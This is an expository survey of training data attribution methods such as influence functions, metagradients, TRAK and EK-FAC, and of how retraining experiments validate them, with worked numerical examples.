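# Metagradients and influence functions: attributing a trained model's behaviour to individual training examples

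## The question and how answers are checked

Training data attribution is the study of how individual training examples affect a trained model's behaviour. Its central question is what the model would do differently if one example, such as a single photograph or web page, had been missing from the training set. The direct test is to remove the example and train again, which requires a full training run for each answer. Koh and Liang, in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), applied influence functions, a method from statistics, to neural networks. Influence functions estimate the answer from the finished model alone, using the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives. Metagradients estimate it by differentiating through the training run itself, step by step. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), made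 that computation practical for models with billions of parameters, and Ilyas and Engstrom, in *MAGIC* (2025), turned it into an attribution method.

### Influence and resemblance

Attribution in this sense differs from searching the training set for text that looks like the output. Searching is useful and takes far less computation. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that finds passages in a language model's answer that occur word for word in its 4.6 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) of training data. The search takes about 4.5 seconds. They warn users not to read a match as a cause of the answer.

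The training examples that most affect a model's answer can be different from the ones that state it. In *TRAK* (2023), Park, Georgiev and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on a collection of abstracts, each labelled with the facts it states, and picked 50 questions that the model then answered correctly. Next, they removed some abstracts and fine-tuned again. Removing the abstracts that state the answers cut accuracy on those questions by 12%, and removing the ones that BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, ranked as most similar to the questions cut it by 10%. Removing the abstracts that their own attribution method picked cut it by 34%.

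Labelling errors may explain some of the gap, though Park and colleagues doubt that they explain all of it. A model can combine two abstracts to reach an answer that neither contains. It can also learn from a pattern, so a sentence stating that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian may help it work out what to call a person from Korea. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) reports a related result for a model with 8 billion parameters. BM25 was better than the best gradient-based method at finding text that states a fact, but examples that did not state the fact could still influence the prediction. Examples that stated the fact and examples that influenced the prediction overlapped more as models improved, so the distinction may matter less for stronger models.

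Training examples that resemble a test example can even make the model's prediction on it worse. In a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, Koh and Liang found training images of a 7 that made the model less confident that a test image was a 7.

### Weights on the data

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. GPT-2 small, a language model that researchers often use for attribution tests, has 124 million of them. The loss measures how badly the model does on an example, and the gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss would rise if each parameter rose a little. A training step computes this gradient on a small batch of examples and changes the parameters slightly in a direction that should lower the loss. A training run repeats this step, often thousands of times.

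Ilyas and Engstrom bring the data into this calculus by attaching a number to each of the n training examples. This number, the data weight w_i, multiplies the loss of example i during training. A weight of 1 uses the example normally, a weight of 0 removes it, and a weight of 0.5 makes it contribute half its usual gradient to every step that includes it. The list w = (w_1, …, w_n) describes a training set, and (1, …, 1) is the set the developers used.

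The learning algorithm A takes w and returns the final parameters, A(w). It covers everything else about the run: the architecture, the learning rate and, in this set-up, the starting parameters and the order of the data. A measurement φ turns those parameters into one number, for instance the loss on a particular test photograph. That number is the query, the thing to explain. Chaining the two gives the training function:

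f(w) = φ(A(w))

Each evaluation of f requires training a model. Engstrom and colleagues define a "metaparameter" as any setting fixed before training and treated as a continuous variable, and a "metagradient" as the derivative of f with respect to such settings. Here the metaparameters are the data weights.

Fractional weights make it possible to differentiate a model's behaviour with respect to the weight of each training example. If each example is either in or out, there are no such derivatives, and n examples allow 2^n training sets. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 training images, that number has more than 15,000 digits. The Shapley value credits each example with its average effect across subsets of the rest, and computing it exactly would take 2^n training runs, according to *Bergson* (2026), a paper on an open-source attribution library. Even removing one image at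 a time and retraining is slow. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) cut the training time on half of CIFAR-10 to 17 seconds on one graphics processor, but 50,000 runs at that speed would still take almost ten days.

With continuous weights, a single derivative can stand in for all those runs. The number ∂f/∂w_i is the rate at which the output changes as the weight on example i moves away from 1, and the metagradient collects all n rates. They define a first-order Taylor expansion, a flat approximation to f around the training set that the developers used:

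f(w) ≈ f(1, …, 1) + Σ_i (∂f/∂w_i) · (w_i − 1)

Now set the weight to 0 for every example in some set R and leave the rest at 1. Each removed example contributes its rate times −1, so

change in f ≈ − Σ_(i in R) ∂f/∂w_i

This is the linear prediction, the sum of the removed examples' scores with the sign flipped. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that the metagradient does not depend on R, so computing it once yields a prediction for every possible subset.

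Statisticians know this kind of approximation as the infinitesimal jackknife. Giordano, Stephenson, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, used it to avoid repeated refitting in cross-validation and proved bounds on its error. (Formulas in this literature differ by a factor of n. Koh and Liang, for example, average the loss over the training set, so that removing an example lowers its weight by 1/n instead of by 1.)

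### A model with three data points

An example simple enough to work by hand shows where the linear prediction goes wrong. The model has one parameter, θ, and the training set is the numbers 1, 2 and 6. Training finds the θ that minimizes ½ Σ w_i (θ − x_i)², and the query is θ.

The minimum is the weighted average, θ = Σ w_i x_i / Σ w_i, which equals 3 when all the weights are 1. Differentiating gives ∂θ/∂w_i = (x_i − θ) / Σ w_i, so the score of the point x = 6 is (6 − 3)/3 = 1. By the linear approximation, removing that point lowers θ by 1. But the remaining points, 1 and 2, have an average of 1.5, so the true change is −1.5.

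The derivative is correct. Lowering the weight on the 6 from 1 to 0.9 reduces θ by 0.103, close to the predicted 0.1. But the slope rises from 1 at full weight to 2.25 at zero weight, because the total weight shrinks and each remaining unit of weight has a larger share. A correct derivative can therefore mispredict the effect of removing the example entirely.

Two known corrections to the linear prediction work in this example. *A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Jordan and Broderick, 2019) adds further terms of the Taylor series, of which the linear prediction is the first. The successive estimates here are −1, −1.33 and −1.44, which approach −1.5. The other correction comes from a classical formula for logistic regression, a simple classifier, that Park and colleagues use as the starting point of TRAK. It divides the linear prediction by one minus a term for how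 strongly an example affects its own fit. The corresponding term for the 6 is 1/3, and −1 divided by 2/3 is exactly −1.5.

The same arithmetic covers every other removal:

| Points removed | Predicted change in θ | True change in θ |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −1 | −1.5 |
| 1 | +0.67 | +1 |
| 2 | +0.33 | +0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | +1 | +3 |
| 1 and 6 | −0.33 | −1 |
| 2 and 6 | −0.67 | −2 |

The true change is 1.5 times the prediction when one point is removed and three times when two are removed. For an average of n points with k removed, the factor is n/(n − k), so removing 500 of 50,000 points gives a factor of about 1.01. The error in this example is large mostly because there are so few points. There is no such formula for a neural network, and only experiments can show how nonlinear its training function is.

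Adding up scores causes a second kind of error, which a larger data set does not fix. Suppose two documents state the same fact and the model can learn it from either. Removing only one changes nothing. The simplest formula for such a pair is w_1 + w_2 − w_1·w_2, where each weight is 1 if the document is included and 0 if it is removed. Both derivatives at (1, 1) are zero, so the linear prediction is that removing both documents also changes nothing, but the model actually loses the fact. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, make this objection to every method that sums fixed scores, including MAGIC. The objection applies equally to data that is useful only in combination.

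### Retraining as the check

Leave-one-out retraining, the simplest test of a score, trains the model on all the data and again without example i, then compares the actual change in f with the predicted one. This measures exactly what attribution is meant to estimate, but the effect of one example is usually small and the retraining takes a lot of compute. *LoRIF* (2026) tested just 50 examples from a set of 1,024 text sequences, and repeating everything with 50 random seeds to average out noise brought the total to 2,550 training runs. In online reinforcement learning, where a model's own actions generate its later training data, *RL-IF* (2026) found the signal from a single sample so weak that it also removed samples 4,096 at a time.

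Removing many examples at once gives a stronger signal. Ilyas and colleagues introduced a systematic way to do this in 2022, called datamodels, which predict a trained network's output from the list of examples present in its training. They trained 300,000 small image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and for each test image they fitted a linear function with one coefficient per training image. On new random halves, the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average output of 100 models trained on each half.

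A sum of per-image numbers could track the result of training a deep network, which was not obvious beforehand and is a good reason to take linear predictions seriously. However, the coefficients came from retraining the network many times, so they are more useful as a target for methods that need less compute than as a method for large models.

Park and colleagues turned the idea into a yardstick, the linear datamodeling score or LDS. For one query the calculation goes as follows:

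1. Draw a number of random subsets of the training set, all of the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and measure the query on it.
3. Predict each of those measurements by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset. (Taking minus the sum over the removed examples gives the same ranking.)
4. Rank the subsets by predicted output and by real output, and compute the correlation between the two rankings, known as Spearman's correlation.

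A score of 1 means the method put the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 is the score expected from a random order. Researchers then average the scores over many queries.

The size of the subsets matters a lot when comparing published figures. Ilyas and colleagues mostly removed half of the data, whereas Ilyas and Engstrom removed as little as 1%. A linear approximation is most accurate near the point where it touches the curve, so removing less data makes the test easier.

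The LDS has become the standard metric, but it takes a lot of compute. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) studied its errors on CIFAR-10 by training 40 models on each of 300 subsets, or 12,000 in all. They found that random variation between retraining runs pulls the score toward zero, and that using too few subsets also biases it. After they corrected for the bias from too few subsets, 32 subsets gave the same accuracy as 96 did with the ordinary calculation.

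Even a perfectly measured LDS does not measure the size of the prediction errors. In the three-point example, the predicted order is right for both single removals and pairs, so the LDS is 1 in both cases, even though the predictions for pairs are too small by a factor of three. Such errors may not matter to someone who only wants to rank examples by importance, but they matter a great deal to someone deciding whether a deletion would push a model's error past some limit.

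The subsets are also random, whereas people usually delete related data, such as one author's books or every page on a topic. If each subset omits 1% of the data, both copies of a duplicated document are missing from only about one subset in 10,000, so a method that handles duplicates badly can still score close to 1. Ilyas and colleagues did test their datamodels on targeted removals of between 10 and 1,280 training images, picked for their similarity to a test image or for their large scores. The predicted and real changes still correlated at 0.96 on CIFAR-10. But those datamodels were regressions on hundreds of thousands of retrained networks, and their success does not guarantee that scores from a single derivative would do as well.

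## Influence functions and their approximations for neural networks

Statisticians studied how a single data point affects a fitted model long before neural networks were common. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) treats an estimator, such as a mean or a median, as a function of the data and uses its first derivative to study how robust it is to small changes in the data. For example, an extreme value can move a mean arbitrarily far but has only a limited effect on a median. The infinitesimal jackknife, which Jaeckel described in a 1972 Bell Laboratories memorandum, uses a similar derivative with respect to weights on the data points.

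When a model has been trained to an optimum, a formula gives this derivative from the final parameters, without a record of the training steps.

### Deriving the formula

Suppose training finds the parameters θ* that minimize the weighted average loss (1/n) Σ w_i L(z_i, θ), where z_i is training example i. At the minimum the gradient is zero:

(1/n) Σ_i w_i ∇L(z_i, θ*) = 0

The individual gradients are usually not zero, but they sum to zero. In the example with the data points 1, 2 and 6, the loss is ½(θ − x)² and θ* is 3, so the three gradients are 2, 1 and −3.

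If the weight w_j changes slightly, θ* has to move to keep the sum at zero. Differentiating the condition with respect to w_j, with all the weights at 1, shows how far:

(1/n) ∇L(z_j, θ*) + H · ∂θ*/∂w_j = 0

The left-hand term is the direct effect of giving example j more weight. The other term is the change in all the gradients as the parameters move, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Solving for the movement gives

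∂θ*/∂w_j = −(1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z_j, θ*)

By the chain rule, the derivative of a query φ is this vector's dot product with ∇φ. Removing an example lowers its weight by 1, which flips the sign. Removing z therefore changes the loss on a test example by about

(1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

This is the influence function. In the three-point example, the query is θ itself, so ∇φ is 1. The second derivative of each point's loss is 1, so H is 1. The derivative for the point 6 is −(1/3) × 1 × (−3) = 1, the same score as before.

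The prediction is −1 rather than the true −1.5 because the formula still divides by the Hessian for all three points after one is removed. Keeping this Hessian means the same inverse can be used for every example, so there is no need to compute a new one for each.

Each step of the derivation needs an assumption. The gradient is zero only if training has converged. The optimum must be unique, because otherwise θ* is not a function of the weights. A local optimum is enough, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, because the derivation only concerns how the optimum moves within a small neighbourhood. H must also be invertible.

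Large networks often break the last two assumptions together. If a model uses two parameters a and b only through their sum, raising a and lowering b by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged. The loss is flat in that direction, so there are infinitely many optima and H has no inverse. Nearly flat directions also loosen the error bound that Giordano and colleagues proved. The bound grows at least as fast as the square of the largest factor by which H⁻¹ can stretch a vector, and a nearly flat direction makes that factor huge. When the assumptions hold, the error from leaving out a fixed number of points shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

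### Koh and Liang's method

The Hessian H of a network with p parameters has p² entries. For GPT-2 small, that is about 15 quadrillion entries, which take up about 60 petabytes, and inverting H takes on the order of p³ operations. Koh and Liang avoided storing or inverting H. The product of H and a vector v is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v, and a method from 1994 computes this product for one example in about the time it takes to compute an ordinary gradient.

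For each query, they also solve for the vector s = H⁻¹∇L(z_test) only once. Each training example's score is then a dot product between s and that example's gradient, so a single solve covers the whole training set.

Koh and Liang tried two ways of finding s from Hessian-vector products alone. Conjugate gradients, a standard solver, looks for the vector t that minimizes ½tᵀHt − vᵀt, which is H⁻¹v. Each iteration goes through all the training data. The faster alternative, now known as LiSSA, uses a series that for a single number h reads

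1/h = 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + …

With h = 0.5, the running totals are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. The matrix version starts from v and repeatedly computes

new estimate = v + (I − H_s) × old estimate

where H_s is the Hessian of one randomly drawn training example, or of a small batch. This works if the curvature is positive and not too large, so Koh and Liang scale the loss down where necessary. Flat directions are slow: with h = 0.01 the series needs about 460 terms to come within 1% of the answer.

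Without the inverse Hessian, the score would be a dot product of gradients, a kind of similarity measure. Koh and Liang tested this simplified score on their classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s. Because pixel values are never negative, it made every training 7 look helpful for recognizing a test 7, and every 1 look harmful. The score identified the harmful 7s only when it included the inverse Hessian. The inverse gives more weight to gradients in directions where the loss on the rest of the data rises slowly.

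A network that has not converged can have negative curvature in some directions, in which case the series diverges. Koh and Liang address this with damping, which adds a small number λ to the curvature in every direction, replacing H with H + λI. Suppose the curvature in one direction is 0.0001. The undamped inverse multiplies that component of the gradient by 10,000, but with λ = 0.01 the factor is only 99. For a direction with a curvature of 10, the factor hardly changes. Damping is equivalent to penalizing movement away from the final parameters, so it also shrinks any real effects along flat directions. The scores therefore depend on λ, and the theory gives no rule for choosing it.

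Koh and Liang checked the results by retraining. Their easiest case was a logistic regression on all ten handwritten digits, with 55,000 training images and 7,840 parameters. They took a misclassified test image and the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on it, then retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes matched closely. LiSSA was also accurate with ten repeats of 5,000 iterations each. A single repeat was noisier but still found the most influential images.

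Their neural network was much smaller, with 2,616 parameters, and was trained on a tenth of the images. It had not converged after 500,000 steps, and its Hessian had negative curvature, so they used λ = 0.01. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86. This is encouraging, but the test was lenient. Instead of retraining from scratch, they continued from the trained parameters for 30,000 steps without the removed image. That measures how the trained network would adjust, but full retraining could lead to different parameters. Later tests on deeper networks, which the next section covers, were less favourable.

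They also tried the hinge loss of a support vector machine (another simple classifier), which consists of two straight lines that meet at a kink. Because the lines are straight, the second derivative doesn't indicate how close an example is to the kink, and the formula greatly overestimated the effects. Replacing the hinge with a smooth curve, only for the influence calculation, brought the correlation with real retraining to 0.95. Many neural networks contain units with the same kind of kink.

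### The Gauss-Newton matrix

Another way to deal with negative curvature is to replace the Hessian with a matrix that never has any. The curvature of a network's loss has two sources. The loss curves as a function of the network's outputs, and the outputs curve as a function of the parameters. Written out for one example,

Hessian = JᵀH_out J + Σ_k (∂L/∂u_k) ∇²u_k

where u_k are the outputs, J holds their derivatives with respect to the parameters, and H_out holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The Gauss-Newton matrix G is the average of JᵀH_out J over the training data. Dropping the other term amounts to treating the network as linear in its parameters near their final values.

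For a model with one parameter θ, output θ², target 1 and loss ½(θ² − 1)², the true curvature is the sum of the Gauss-Newton term, 4θ², and the dropped term, 2(θ² − 1). At θ = 0.5 these are 1 and −1.5, so the true curvature is −0.5 and the Gauss-Newton curvature is 1. At θ = 1 the model fits its target perfectly, so the dropped term is zero and the two curvatures agree. The dropped term is the model's error, θ² − 1, times the second derivative of its output, 2. The approximation is therefore good when the model fits its data well or its outputs are nearly linear in the parameters.

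For the usual losses, G has no negative eigenvalues, so adding any positive damping λI makes it invertible. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) compute scores with (G + λI)⁻¹ in place of H⁻¹. These scores are exact derivatives for a modified training problem, the proximal Bregman response function, which keeps the model close to its final state.

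For language models with the standard loss, G also equals the Fisher information matrix, which needs only first derivatives. To estimate it, one runs training text through the model, samples each next token from the model's own predictions, and averages the outer product of each resulting gradient with itself. Using the real next tokens would produce a different matrix with worse properties.

But G is as large as the Hessian, so using it still requires an iterative solver or further approximation. LiSSA often takes thousands of iterations, each needing at least as much compute as a gradient, and must be rerun for every query. Before 2023, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were image models with 300 million parameters.

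### EK-FAC and language models with 52 billion parameters

Grosse and colleagues used eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC) to apply influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC builds on an older approximation, K-FAC, which simplifies G in two ways.

K-FAC ignores interactions between layers, so G becomes a set of separate blocks, one per layer. Within a layer, the gradient of the weights is the product of two vectors: the layer's inputs a, and the gradient s that flows back to its outputs. K-FAC treats a and s as statistically independent. The block for that layer then splits into two much smaller matrices:

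G_layer ≈ A ⊗ S, with A = average of aaᵀ and S = average of ssᵀ

The symbol ⊗ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the two matrices' inverses. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, and therefore 4 million weights, the full block has 16 trillion entries, whereas A and S together have 17 million.

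EK-FAC corrects some of the error from the independence assumption. It keeps the eigenvectors of A and S as its directions, but measures the average squared gradient along each of the 4 million combined directions instead of deriving it from A and S. In the example, this adds 4 million numbers, for a total of 21 million, which take 5.25 times the memory of the layer's weights. Damping only requires adding λ to each measured value. Grosse and colleagues set λ to a tenth of the average of the layer's measured values.

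Fitting these matrices takes a lot of compute but happens only once per model. After that, each query needs only a few matrix multiplications, whereas LiSSA would need thousands of steps. To handle their largest models, Grosse and colleagues simplified the method further by dividing each layer's matrices into smaller blocks and computing influence only through the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a language model's parameters. The calculation treats the attention layers and embeddings as fixed, so it misses any influence that passes through changes to them.

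A fast inverse leaves one large cost, since the score also needs the gradient of every training example. Computing those for an entire pretraining corpus takes about as much computation as the pretraining itself, which Grosse and colleagues put at millions of dollars, and a naive method would repeat it for every query. They tried two ways around this:

- A keyword filter keeps the 10,000 training sequences that share the most distinctive words with the query. This is cheap but favours word overlap, and it can hide the cases where a model generalizes from text with different wording.
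- Query batching computes each training gradient once and compares it with many queries at the same time. To hold hundreds of queries in memory, they compressed each layer's query gradient to a matrix of rank 32, which barely changed the scores.

With batching, they scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens for most of their experiments. This was only a fraction of the training data, so they may have missed more influential sequences.

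Retraining models of this size was infeasible, so they tested the method against the modified problem described above, using small networks and a language model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and more accurate than a plain dot product of gradients. This is good evidence that EK-FAC approximates the damped Gauss-Newton formula well, but the experiment did not test whether that formula predicts the result of retraining a 52-billion-parameter model.

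### TRAK

*TRAK* (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel) reduces the size of the problem by compressing the gradients themselves. It first replaces the network with a linear model, then uses the classical formula for logistic regression. For a classifier with two classes, the steps are as follows:

1. **Linearize.** Near the final parameters, approximate the network's output on each example as a linear function of the parameters. The output here is the raw score that the network converts into a probability. Training the linearized model is then a logistic regression in which each example's input is its gradient.
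2. **Project.** Multiply each gradient by a random matrix to shorten it from p numbers to k. Park and colleagues used k = 20,000 for CIFAR-10 and 15,000 for ImageNet, a larger image collection. A classical theorem guarantees that random projection roughly preserves dot products between gradients with high probability.
3. **Score.** Let Φ be the table of projected gradients, with one row per training example, and φ(z) the projected gradient of the query. The score of training example i is φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ_i, multiplied by one minus the probability that the model gives to the correct label of i.
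4. **Average.** Repeat this for several models, each trained on a different random subset of the data, and combine the results.
5. **Threshold.** Shrink the scores toward zero and set the smallest ones to exactly zero. This helped only on the tasks with many classes. For ImageNet, Park and colleagues kept 1,000 nonzero scores per test image.

The matrix ΦᵀΦ takes the place of the Hessian and is only k by k, so it can be inverted directly. It is close to a Gauss-Newton matrix for the projected gradients. The full formula also weights each example by the model's uncertainty about it and corrects for how strongly the example affects its own fit. Park and colleagues left out both the weighting and the correction because they made little difference in practice. They also added no damping, since the projection already has a similar stabilizing effect.

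Averaging accounts for most of the compute and storage, because each model in the ensemble must be trained and its gradient computed for every training example. For CIFAR-10, storing 20,000 numbers for each of 50,000 images comes to a billion numbers per model. Each new query then requires only one gradient per model, a projection and some multiplications with stored matrices.

TRAK reached accuracy similar to that of datamodels, which learn their scores from retraining, with less than a hundredth of the computation on average. In one test, which involved finding a small set of CIFAR-10 images whose removal would flip a prediction, TRAK scores from 100 models did about as well as datamodels fitted to 50,000 models. Park and colleagues also found that models stopped before convergence, or several checkpoints from one training run, could replace fully trained independent models with little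 loss of accuracy.

TRAK also scored far higher than influence functions in the comparison, but the influence functions were at a disadvantage because the implementation used only the network's last layer. Including more layers made the solver diverge or run out of memory. TRAK also averages its scores over many models, so they describe what the training procedure tends to produce, whereas the influence function describes one particular model.

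### Cheaper variants since 2024

Recent methods mostly combine these ingredients in ways that suit large models. TrackStar, the gradient-based method from *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, was used with an 8-billion-parameter model to search a corpus of more than 160 billion tokens without a keyword filter. It first rescales each gradient using statistics that the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the parameters) collected during training, then applies a random projection. It then corrects for curvature with a matrix that combines projected gradients from the training data and from the kind of question under study. Including the question gradients reduces the weight of features that all the questions share, such as their format.

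Finally, TrackStar scales every vector to length 1, so that a few training examples with very large gradients do not dominate every list of results. This improves rankings but discards the size of the gradient. TrackStar scores therefore lie between −1 and 1 and do not estimate how much the loss would change, so adding them up does not give a linear prediction in the sense of the previous section.

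ASTRA, a 2025 method, returns to the iterative series and speeds it up with EK-FAC. The series converges slowly when curvature differs greatly between directions, and rescaling with EK-FAC's approximate inverse makes the curvature more even. According to Barez and colleagues, ASTRA is more accurate than EK-FAC alone and needs less tuning than earlier iterative solvers.

TRAK and EK-FAC need an extra pass over the training data after training to compute gradients for all the examples, even though training has already computed and discarded similar ones. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) is designed to avoid this pass by recording gradients during training. The gradient of a layer's weights is a sum over tokens of products between the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs, the same two vectors that K-FAC uses. Traceprop projects both vectors to k numbers before multiplying them, so it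 never forms the full gradient. With k = 8, each layer contributes a block of 64 numbers per example. Traceprop also uses the projected vectors to compute the averages for a small K-FAC correction, which would otherwise require another pass.

Nautiyal measured the cost while fine-tuning language models with LoRA, a technique that freezes the original model and trains small added matrices. The comparison was with LogIX, an existing tool that can also record gradients during training:

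| Model | Traceprop, added training time | LogIX in its fastest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 11.3% | 27.0% |

LogIX's default setting, which makes a separate pass for the curvature statistics, added 148% overhead on the smaller model. Traceprop's overhead was higher on the larger model, but the two measurements also used different number formats, so they do not establish a trend.

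The evidence on accuracy comes from a much smaller transformer trained from scratch, on which Traceprop reached an LDS of 0.641 and LogIX 0.639, a difference well within the noise. Without the curvature correction, Traceprop scored between 0.586 and 0.597, so the correction helps even in such a compressed form. A test on a pretrained model with 160 million parameters was inconclusive because every method scored about 0.07 or less and the retraining runs were too noisy to separate the methods. Nautiyal suggests that a pretrained model fine-tuned on a task it can already partly do hardly depends on any single example.

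Traceprop also departs from the influence function derived at the start of this section, which uses every example's gradient at the final parameters. Traceprop instead uses gradients recorded when the model trained on each example, while the parameters were still changing. In a single paired run, Nautiyal found that these gradients worked as well as gradients from the final model.

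## What retraining tests revealed about influence functions

Koh and Liang tested influence functions mainly by removing one training example at a time and retraining small models. Later studies removed larger groups and used deeper networks. In simple models, the estimates ranked deletions by effect in nearly the right order but were usually too small. In deep networks, the estimates were often only weakly related to the results of retraining, and researchers disagreed about whether the estimates or the tests were at fault.

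### Removing groups from simple models

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, removed groups of training examples from logistic regressions. With regularization (a penalty on large parameters), the loss of such a model has exactly one minimum, so the assumptions behind the formula hold and the main source of error is the size of the deletion. They built 1,700 groups from each of five datasets, which had 1,800 to 55,000 training examples. Each group contained 0.25% to 25% of the data. To make the test hard, they mostly chose groups whose members had something in common, such as similar features, similar gradients or a large predicted effect on the same test example.

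The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99. The actual effects were usually larger than predicted, sometimes by a lot, but the predictions were not reliably too small for groups of training examples whose removal lowers the loss on the test example.

As in the example with the points 1, 2 and 6, the predictions are too small because the formula keeps the Hessian of the full dataset. A Newton step corrects this by using the Hessian of the remaining data. Koh and colleagues found that its predictions were close to the actual effect on most of their datasets. But it requires inverting a new Hessian for every group, which loses much of the reduction in computation.

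Theory does not guarantee a good ranking. If a group consists of k identical copies of one example, the Newton prediction is the influence-function prediction divided by 1 − kh, where h measures how strongly one copy affects its own fit. This correction factor is about 1.1 when kh is 0.1 and 10 when kh is 0.9. It is large when few of the remaining examples resemble the removed ones, so two groups with equal predicted effects can have very different actual effects. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial datasets on which the ranking failed and some predictions had the wrong sign. They could not fully explain why the ranking was so much better on real data. It was also fairly good for groups that arose naturally. When they grouped a language dataset by the crowdworker who wrote each example, the correlation was between 0.77 and 0.86.

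### Deeper networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, repeated this kind of test on neural networks, mostly removing one example at a time. They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, each described by four measurements. A network for Iris is small enough that they could compute the Hessian exactly, which ruled out solver error. They took the one-sixth of training examples with the most influence on one test flower, removed each in turn and continued training from the existing parameters.

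The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay, a standard form of regularization, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deepening it to eight layers also lowered the correlation considerably. The largest curvature of the loss grew with depth, and Basu and colleagues suggested that this was partly the cause.

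They then tested standard image networks. For each network, they picked a test image and compared the estimated and actual effects of the 40 training images that most influenced it. The table shows the rank correlations for networks trained with weight decay, ordered roughly from shallow to deep. MNIST is the collection of handwritten digits that Koh and Liang also used.

| Network | MNIST, highest-loss test image | MNIST, median-loss test image | CIFAR-10, highest-loss test image | CIFAR-10, median-loss test image |
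|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The overall decline is clear, but the individual numbers are imprecise. With 40 unrelated pairs, the rank correlation would typically differ from zero by about 0.16 by chance, so the MNIST results for ResNet50 are barely distinguishable from no relationship. Each number also depends on a single test image, and in the small convolutional network the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. The correlation was also much lower among training images with modest scores than among those with the highest scores, so the method was better at finding the few most important images than at ranking the rest.

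Weight decay did not reliably improve the correlation. On the highest-loss CIFAR-10 image, it raised the correlation from 0.09 to 0.69 for LeNet but lowered it from 0.69 to 0.42 for ResNet18.

On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. However, the retraining measurement was also unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more epochs (passes through the data) without removing any images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change that large could easily hide the effect of removing one image in 1.2 million. They suggested removing groups of images instead, as the linear datamodeling score does.

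### A dispute about the test

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) argued in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* that the validation procedure might be causing the apparent failures. They ran the Iris experiment 50 times with different random starts and found no significant effect of depth or width on the correlation. They attributed the difference between their results and the original study's to the original's lack of statistical testing.

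Their experiment was not an exact replication, because they retrained only the last layer, calculated influence from that layer alone, and removed the training flowers with the highest loss rather than those with the most influence. Even so, their 50 repeats are a good reason to doubt the original Iris results on depth and width.

Two of the original findings were replicated. Regularization again improved the estimates on Iris, and the correlation fell sharply in larger networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Of those networks, only a small fully connected one on MNIST had a significant correlation.

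Epifano and colleagues also criticized the use of rank correlation. They showed an Iris network and an MNIST network that both had a correlation of 0.85, although the predicted effects in the MNIST network differed greatly from the actual ones. A high correlation therefore doesn't guarantee accurate predictions, but this doesn't explain why deep networks had low correlations.

Epifano and colleagues raised a more serious objection to the retraining shortcut, which continues training from the trained parameters to save the time of retraining from scratch. Basu and colleagues had reported that both methods gave similar correlations. But when Epifano and colleagues plotted the test loss during the extra training, it settled smoothly on Iris and jumped abruptly on MNIST. They took the jumps as a sign that the network had left its original minimum, in which case the influence function and the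 retraining would apply to different solutions.

### Five differences between influence functions and retraining

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, had already directly measured the mismatch between influence-function estimates and the results of retraining without one example. They started from retraining and changed the procedure one step at a time until they arrived at the influence-function estimate, which divided the total discrepancy into five parts.

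The warm-start gap is the difference between the results of retraining from scratch and of continuing from the trained parameters. They agree if there is only one minimum, but a large network has many. Suppose a model predicts a for one input and b for another, both targets are 1, and training starts from a = b = 0. Training on both examples gives a = b = 1. If the second example is then removed, retraining from scratch leaves b at 0, because nothing else in the data affects it. Continuing from the trained model leaves b at 1, because the remaining example already has zero loss. A damped influence function also predicts no change, because an example the model fits perfectly has zero gradient.

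The proximity gap comes from damping, which penalises moving away from the trained parameters. In the example with the points 1, 2 and 6, removing the 6 lowers θ by 1.5. With a damping of λ = 1, equal to the curvature of the loss, removing it lowers θ by only 0.6.

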